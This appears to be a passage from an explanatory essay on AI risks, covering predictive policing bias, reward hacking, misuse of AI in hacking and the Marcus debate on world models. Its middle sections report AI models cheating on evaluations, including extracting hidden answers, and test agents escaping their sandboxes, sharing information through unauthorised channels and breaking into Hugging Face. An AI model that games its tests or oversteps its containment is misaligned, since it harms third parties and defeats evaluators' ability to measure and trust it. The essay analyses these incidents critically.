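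The main evidence on the other side comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. A random draw decided each day whether officers received an algorithm's map of 20 small target areas or a human analyst's. The algorithm used reports of burglary and car crime, not drug arrests. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found that the ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but more crime also occurred there.

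This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did over those months. It is weak evidence about feedback, because the maps alternated from day to day and crimes recorded under both kinds entered the same police database, so a loop would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues also caution that their analysis cannot show whether the arrests themselves were biased, and that pessimism may be warranted if a department uses arrests as its data. The R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that several of the researchers who wrote an earlier study of the trial had a financial stake in PredPol. Brantingham and Mohler co-wrote that study.

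*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days in Baltimore to compare predictive software with *hot spots policing*, an older method that sends officers to areas with many past crimes. Both methods developed bias through feedback. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate over this period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over several years. In some simulations the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods, unlike in the Oakland study. A feedback loop amplifies whatever imbalance the records contain, and the direction of that imbalance can differ between cities.

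Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Similar methods remain in use elsewhere. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites a knife crime model deployed at West Midlands Police in England. The benefits are uncertain too. According to the R Street Institute, a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. Nobody has yet followed a real police force for years to measure how much of the bias in its records came from the software.

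### Wrong goals

A system can also do harm through *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, in which it satisfies the literal objective without doing what its designers intended.

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to win races, but they rewarded it for the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet its average score was about 20% higher than human players'. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent, so further training would only have made the program better at circling.

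Current language models also learn partly through rewards, for example when the code they write passes a program's tests. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at an easy task, solving it honestly 600 times and fooling the test 20 times. Cheating accounts for about 3% of the rewarded attempts. If the task is so hard that the model solves it honestly only once but still fools the test 20 times, cheating accounts for 95%, and training will mostly teach the model to cheat.

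Cheating by AI models has begun to interfere with measuring what they can do. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

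| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the figures robust, and judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

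METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its post, but says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see. If a later model cheated much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

In July 2026 the same kind of behaviour affected another company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than it uses for products. The models, running as many separate agents, escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them and shared information through unauthorised channels. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI names the models' attempts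 to cheat by finding solutions online as a primary cause.

The details resemble the example of the hard task. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the test systems had become more common during an earlier training run, which had rewarded some of these attempts. Many agents already had an answer the test would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found it. They continued the intrusion for days without raising their scores.

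The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were looking for solutions, not trying to cause damage. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who had studied the intrusion and thought the agent he examined "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents recognised that their actions might be unauthorised but carried on. Even without malice, an intrusion takes up the victim's time and exposes its data.

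Wrong goals were only part of the cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment, meaning the match between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions, as of security. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of what happened during training therefore rests mostly on OpenAI's own investigation.

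### Deliberate misuse

In *deliberate misuse*, the last of the nine risks, a person uses AI to cause harm on purpose. By contrast, nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

AI can help such a person do things that were previously too difficult, or do familiar things more cheaply. Suppose a fraudster gains $1,000 from each successful deception and spends $20 on labour for each person he approaches. The fraud is profitable only if more than 2% of his targets fall for it. If a chatbot cuts the cost to 20 cents, the fraud is profitable at any success rate above 0.02%, or one target in 5,000. He can then profitably target many people who weren't worth approaching before, even if the chatbot's messages are no more convincing than his own.

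In one of the best-documented cases of deliberate misuse, attackers used Claude in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, spent about ten days investigating, and disclosed it in November. The company estimated that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Anthropic closed the accounts and informed the organisations affected.

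Claude's unreliability also made the attack harder. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. A hacker who simply trusted its reports would have been overattributing, as a lawyer does by filing citations that an AI invented.

Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in appearing capable and vigilant. Some security researchers criticised the company for not publishing the technical details that would have let others check its account or look for the same attackers. The Chinese government denied involvement. Anthropic did not name the victims, and outsiders cannot verify the 80% to 90% figure or say how many of the attacks would have succeeded without AI.

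The extent of misuse is even harder to establish. A developer can detect misuse only on its own service, and it sees only the part of an operation that passes through its model. People can also run models with public parameters on their own computers, where no developer monitors them. A rise in reported cases may therefore reflect more misuse, better detection or greater willingness to publish. Reported cases also overrepresent careless attackers, because they are easier to catch.

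### How the five risks would change in a better system

If developers fixed the first four risks, people would know exactly what a system can do, and the system would cope with unfamiliar conditions, learn from a few examples and ignore accidental patterns. Model collapse and data poisoning would then become much less serious. Both are problems mainly because developers need more text than they can check. If a system could learn from a small library, developers could vet every document.

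Amplified bias would also become less serious, but it would not disappear. In the example of the two districts, the patrol never visited district B, and even a more intelligent system could not find unrecorded crimes in the records. It might detect that the records reflect where officers went and recommend patrols elsewhere, but the police would have to be willing to send them.

Fixing the first four risks would help less with wrong goals. The boat-racing program played its game well, and a better player would have found the lagoon sooner. A more capable model may better understand what its designers meant and still not act on it, as with the agents that recognised their own actions as possibly unauthorised. OpenAI reports that its models' reward hacks have become more complex as the models have become more capable. METR's finding fits this, although one model's high rate of cheating could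 also reflect how OpenAI trained it or how METR worded the tasks.

Deliberate misuse depends least on the first four risks and would probably get worse without them. The attackers who used Claude would have been faster if it had never invented a password. Better systems also help defenders find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, so more capable AI need not lead to more successful attacks. But defenders have to install each repair on every vulnerable computer, because an attacker needs only one that somebody missed. Hoffmann's finding that harm had so far correlated only weakly with capability is some reason to doubt that misuse would get worse, but it covers incidents up to 2025, most of which involved systems that could not have carried out either of these intrusions.

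## Do the failures share one cause?

If the first four risks had one cause, developers could reduce all of them by removing it. Marcus and Davis believe that they do, and that the cause is the way the systems are designed. Pieced together from their book and articles, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, extracts statistical regularities from its training data.
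2. To behave dependably in new conditions, a system needs models of objects, causes and people.
3. Deep learning systems do not acquire such models from data alone.
4. The failures will therefore persist until developers change the design.

In the newspaper article *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, Marcus and Davis (2019) wrote that AI needs to do something "completely different", not just get better at what it already does. They wanted computers that grasp time, space and causality "from the moment of their assembly". As an example, they searched Google for "Did George Washington own a computer?" None of the first ten results gave the answer, though it requires knowing only when Washington lived and when the computer was invented. *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate*, in the London Review of Books, takes their book to mean that machine learning "will always fall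 short", a strong claim that later progress can test.

### Marcus's critique of 2018

Marcus (2018) listed ten concerns about deep networks in *Deep Learning*. Several are now familiar, such as the need for large amounts of data, poor transfer, and classifiers that are easy to fool. He also objected that the networks are opaque, make little use of existing knowledge, and have no built-in way to tell causes from correlations.

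He traced many of these faults to a weakness he had found in 1997, when he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output. He trained them only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The networks copied some new even numbers but failed on every odd one. For example, they answered 14 (1110) when the input was 15 (1111).

The correct last digit was 0 in every training example, so a network could achieve a low loss by always outputting 0 there. The weights on the last input digit also never changed, because training adjusts each weight in proportion to its input, which was always 0.

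The training examples did not rule out the network's answer, because they all fit both "copy the number" and "copy every digit but the last, then write 0". A person prefers the first rule because she assumes that every digit works the same way. An engineer can build in that assumption by using the same weights for every digit, and Marcus acknowledges that image classifiers already do something similar for positions in a picture. But adding odd numbers to the training set would also work. The experiment shows that a network can miss an obvious rule, but not whether better design or broader data is the more effective remedy in general.

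Marcus proposed *hybrid* systems, also called neurosymbolic, which combine deep learning with symbolic AI. A symbolic program applies explicit rules to symbols, just as the equation f = ma gives the right force for any mass and acceleration, including values nobody has tried. He wanted to keep using deep learning, but "simply as one tool among many".

*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) goes further, arguing that AI will not be robust unless it reasons over detailed internal models of the world. Marcus told GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that he had dropped his clothes off at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and asked where they were. It answered "at my mom's house". The answer was a place, as the question required, but GPT-2 had not kept track of the clothes. Video games keep track of objects by storing each one's location and updating it when the object moves.

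### Observing and intervening

The first premise relies on a distinction that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made precise. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. Questions of association concern what one observation indicates about another, for example whether customers who buy toothpaste are likely to buy floss. Questions of intervention concern what would happen if somebody acted, for example by doubling a price. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

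Suppose a hotel charges either $100 or $200 a night, and usually charges more in the high season.

| Season | Share of all nights | Nights priced at $200 | Rooms filled at $100 | Rooms filled at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 90% | 95% | 80% |
| Low | 50% | 10% | 50% | 30% |

Of the nights priced at $200, 90% are in the high season, so the hotel fills 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of its rooms on those nights. On nights priced at $100, it fills 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 50% = 54.5%. A model trained on these records will correctly predict more guests on expensive nights. But charging $200 every night would fill only 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55% of the rooms, while charging $100 every night would fill 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%, because the higher price drives guests away in both seasons.

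Pearl writes P(y | x) for the probability of y when we observe x, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability when we set x ourselves. With z for the season, the second calculation is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), summed over the values of z.

This formula is correct if the season affects both price and demand, and nothing else does. Suppose instead that z records whether a travel site recommended the hotel that night, and that the site's decision depends on the price. Then the effect of charging $200 includes its effect on recommendations, and the right answer is 75%. The records could contain the same numbers in both cases, so the manager can't determine which answer to use by collecting more of them. She needs an experiment or some knowledge of how hotels work.

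The first premise is fair to the method of pretraining, since predicting the next token is learning by observation, but it understates how much causal information the data contain. The training text includes reports of other people's experiments, so a model can read that aspirin relieved headaches in a trial without having to infer this from records of who took aspirin. Many language models now also receive reinforcement learning, which lets them learn from the consequences of what they do. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) matches Pearl's levels to types of machine learning, and it places multi-armed bandits, programs that choose actions and learn from the results, at the level of intervention.

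### The theorem on robust agents

Pearl also asserted that robustness requires a causal model of the environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. An agent's regret is the amount by which its average result falls short of the best possible. They showed that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of distribution shifts, its decisions contain an approximate causal model of the environment. The model is exact when regret is zero, and for small regret the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to the regret.

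The proof shows how an observer could recover the model by watching when the agent changes its decision. Suppose a treatment is worth giving if the chance of a disease exceeds 50%, and an unknown share p of patients have the disease. The observer tells the agent that people who certainly have the disease have replaced a random fraction q of the patients. The chance that a patient has the disease is now q + (1 − q)p. If the agent starts to recommend treatment when q reaches 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2, which means the agent behaves as though 20% of the original patients have the disease. More complicated mixtures of changes reveal how the variables affect one another.

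The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent copes with every *local intervention*, a change to one variable by a rule that ignores the others, such as adding 10 to every patient's blood pressure. It also copes with random mixtures of such changes.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This strengthens the theorem, because coping with unknown changes is at least as hard.
- The agent's decision does not alter the environment that determines its result. A diagnosis satisfies this condition, but a police patrol does not if it deters crime. Richens and Everitt expect that they could relax this assumption.
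- The best decision depends on conditions in the environment. There are also exceptions for environments with very finely tuned probabilities.

This is good support for the second premise about causes, though it does not cover models of objects or people as such. The theorem also concerns extremely broad robustness, so a mole classifier that only has to work with five known cameras may need much less causal knowledge. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), which proves a related result, even an optimal agent need not learn how its environment changes if it considers only the immediate result of each action.

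The third premise remains open because the theorem applies regardless of how the agent learned or was designed. If a neural network trained only on data became this robust, it would have a causal model, and the third premise would be false. Richens and Everitt point out that training cannot produce the model if the data do not determine it. Hospital records of symptoms x and diseases y fit P(x) × P(y | x) and P(y) × P(x | y) equally well, so the records alone usually can't show whether diseases cause symptoms or the reverse. This limit also applies to a hybrid system unless somebody supplies the missing knowledge, but they can do that in ordinary text as well as in a programmed rule.

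### Looking for world models inside networks

A *world model*, in this debate, is an internal representation of the state of some part of the world and how it changes. Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for one in a network they had trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. They gave the network only lists of moves, never a board. The usual method is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some fact, such as the colour of the piece on a square, from the network's internal activity. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that linear probes can recover the whole Othello board with more than 99% accuracy. It also cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found representations of geographic location and calendar time in Llama 2, a language model from Meta.

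A probe may detect information that the network does not use. But when the researchers in the Othello study altered the network's internal board, its predicted moves changed to match. Richens and Everitt note that this worked even for boards outside the training distribution. The network had therefore acquired something like a model of the game from data alone, which contradicts the third premise as an absolute claim.

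Other experiments support a weaker form of the premise. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

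The predicted forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues used software to search for a formula that fit the predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, three of which did not include distance. With predictions from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the software found the correct law every time. The transformer had learned to extend orbits without learning a general law of gravity that it could apply to another task.

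They found a similar result for Othello. They labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned networks on a few examples, and checked whether different lists of moves that led to the same board received the same label. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 after learning to predict moves and 0.71 without that training. The training improved the scores of the other four types of network, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart. When a network reconstructed a board wrongly, the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the right one. The networks had apparently learned only enough about the board to pick a legal move.

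These findings are compatible with the probe results, because a network can represent a board without relying on that representation when it learns a new task. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument that internal representations may be unavailable for later predictions. Its title indicates, however, that a few worked examples can get a language model to use them. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes language models as "often reactive rather than truly predictive" and points to failures in multi-step causal reasoning.

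*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) identifies three *inductive biases*, or built-in preferences for some patterns over others, that were missing from the design of the planetary experiment. One is spatial smoothness. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network each bin as a separate token, so the input didn't show which bins were close together. The amount of past data the network receives also matters. With a long history, it can fit a curve to the whole orbit, as Kepler did. With only the latest positions, it has to work out how the planet is accelerating, as Newton did.

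Marcus can fairly cite this as support, since the original design did not find the law despite 20 billion tokens of data. But the biases contain little physics, and the repaired system is still a transformer that learns from examples. The result is stronger evidence for designing better networks than for adding a separate system of explicit rules.

### Scale, objectives and careless deployment

One rival explanation is that the failing systems were too small or had too little data. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that researchers' attempts to build human knowledge into AI repeatedly lose to methods that make better use of growing computing power. Marcus quotes Sutton's claim that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He replied that Sutton's examples, such as board games and speech recognition, are closed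 tasks, while common sense is open-ended.

Progress since then has weakened that reply. Current chatbots can easily answer questions like the one about the dry cleaner, and many of the failures that Queen and Zou retested have disappeared. As far as is publicly known, nobody fixed them by programming concepts of time, space and causality into a chatbot. But scale cannot remove every failure, because more data of the same kind only strengthens a shortcut.

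Some failures instead come from a poor objective. Group DRO made the Waterbirds classifier much more accurate on its worst group without giving it a model of birds or water. The program that predicted health costs is a clearer case. Even with perfect causal knowledge of medicine, it would have given Black patients low scores, because its task was to predict spending and hospitals spent less on them.

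People's choices explain other failures. Uber disabled the car's automatic braking, and the lawyers in *Mata* did not look up their citations. Marcus himself wrote in 2018 that the "real problem lies in misunderstanding" what deep learning is good for, so his diagnosis includes the user's judgement. Overattribution is by definition a human mistake. The lack of a world model also cannot explain data dredging in general, since the researchers who concluded that aspirin did not protect women understood strokes, drugs and patients well.

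The shared-cause argument is stronger for shortcuts and distribution shift. A system with the information that pneumonia affects the lungs, and that a metal token in the corner of an X-ray does not, could use it to ignore the token. But a different objective or X-rays from more hospitals might have produced the same improvement, so there are two other possible explanations.

### What hybrid systems have achieved

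Hybrid systems have existed for a long time. In *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, Marcus and Davis note that the first program to beat champions at Go combined deep learning with a search through possible moves. They also compare two driving systems. The chipmaker Nvidia used a single network to turn images into steering, while Waymo used separate modules. Nvidia's system typically ran for a few hours before a person had to intervene, and Waymo's ran for thousands of hours. This suggests that separate modules help, but Waymo also had more sensors and had spent much longer on the problem.

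A hybrid design doesn't ensure robustness. KataGo combines a network with search and still lost to the ring attack. Uber's software in Tempe represented objects explicitly and had programmed rules about their likely goals, which is close to what Marcus recommends, but another rule made it discard the pedestrian's past positions. An explicit model is useful only if it is correct, although engineers can at least find and change a faulty rule, as Uber's engineers did.

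In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argued in 2025 that OpenAI and xAI had proved him right by adopting the neurosymbolic approach without admitting it. These models can write a program, run it in a code interpreter and use the result. The interpreter is a symbolic system that compensates for a weakness of neural networks by carrying out each step of a calculation exactly. A network that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, will complete 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

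The interpreter can't correct a misunderstanding of the problem. A model that wrongly subtracts Oliver's five small kiwis will write a program that reliably returns 185. Proof checkers have the same limit, because they confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question.

Critics object that Marcus has weakened his claim, and that a language model with access to an interpreter is far from the rebuilt AI he once called for. He did recommend combining tools in 2018, so the modest version of his claim is not new, and tool use supports it. But tool use offers little support for his stronger demands, for innate concepts in 2019 and detailed internal models in 2020, because they go well beyond running code.

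In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with a proof checker, and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a language model had solved five of the six new problems by reasoning in ordinary language, without a proof checker. The more general method had overtaken the hybrid, much as one would expect from Sutton's essay.

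Reasoning models do not confirm the simplest scaling view, that larger models alone would be enough, either. On the first ARC-AGI tasks, making language models larger helped much less than training one to reason at length. A February 2025 article by Marcus in Fortune had a headline saying that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". But Sutton had recommended both learning and search, and training a model to try out lines of reasoning uses computation for both. On this evidence, his general lesson has held up better than either the simplest scaling view or the demand for innate concepts.

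### The dispute in 2026

Marcus still wants a change of direction. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*, he thinks developers need to "ditch LLMs" (large language models) to reach AGI, which is blunter than his 2018 comparison with a toolbox. He has also written that he would rather see another trillion dollars go to "new, hybrid approaches" than to language models. His April 2026 article in Fortune had a more cautious title, "9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)".

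Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, agrees with much of the diagnosis. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him saying that current systems "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they can manipulate language. But he wants machines to learn world models, largely from video and other sensory data, without hand-written symbols. He therefore accepts the third premise for language models but rejects it for learning in general. In 2018, Marcus called learning from video useful but did not think it would solve the problems he had listed.

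LeCun's approach has attracted investors. Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) describes a wave of announcements over the previous year about "world models", here meaning systems that simulate the physical world. *From Tokens to States* disputes the idea that developers must start again. It presents language models as a restricted type of world model, which developers can extend by removing one restriction at a time.

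A fair test would be to train a hybrid system and a purely learned one on the same data with the same amount of computation, then compare how much accuracy each loses when conditions change. The planetary experiments come close on a small scale. No comparable test appears to exist for systems as large as the leading language models, whose developers add data, computation, tools and new training methods all at once.
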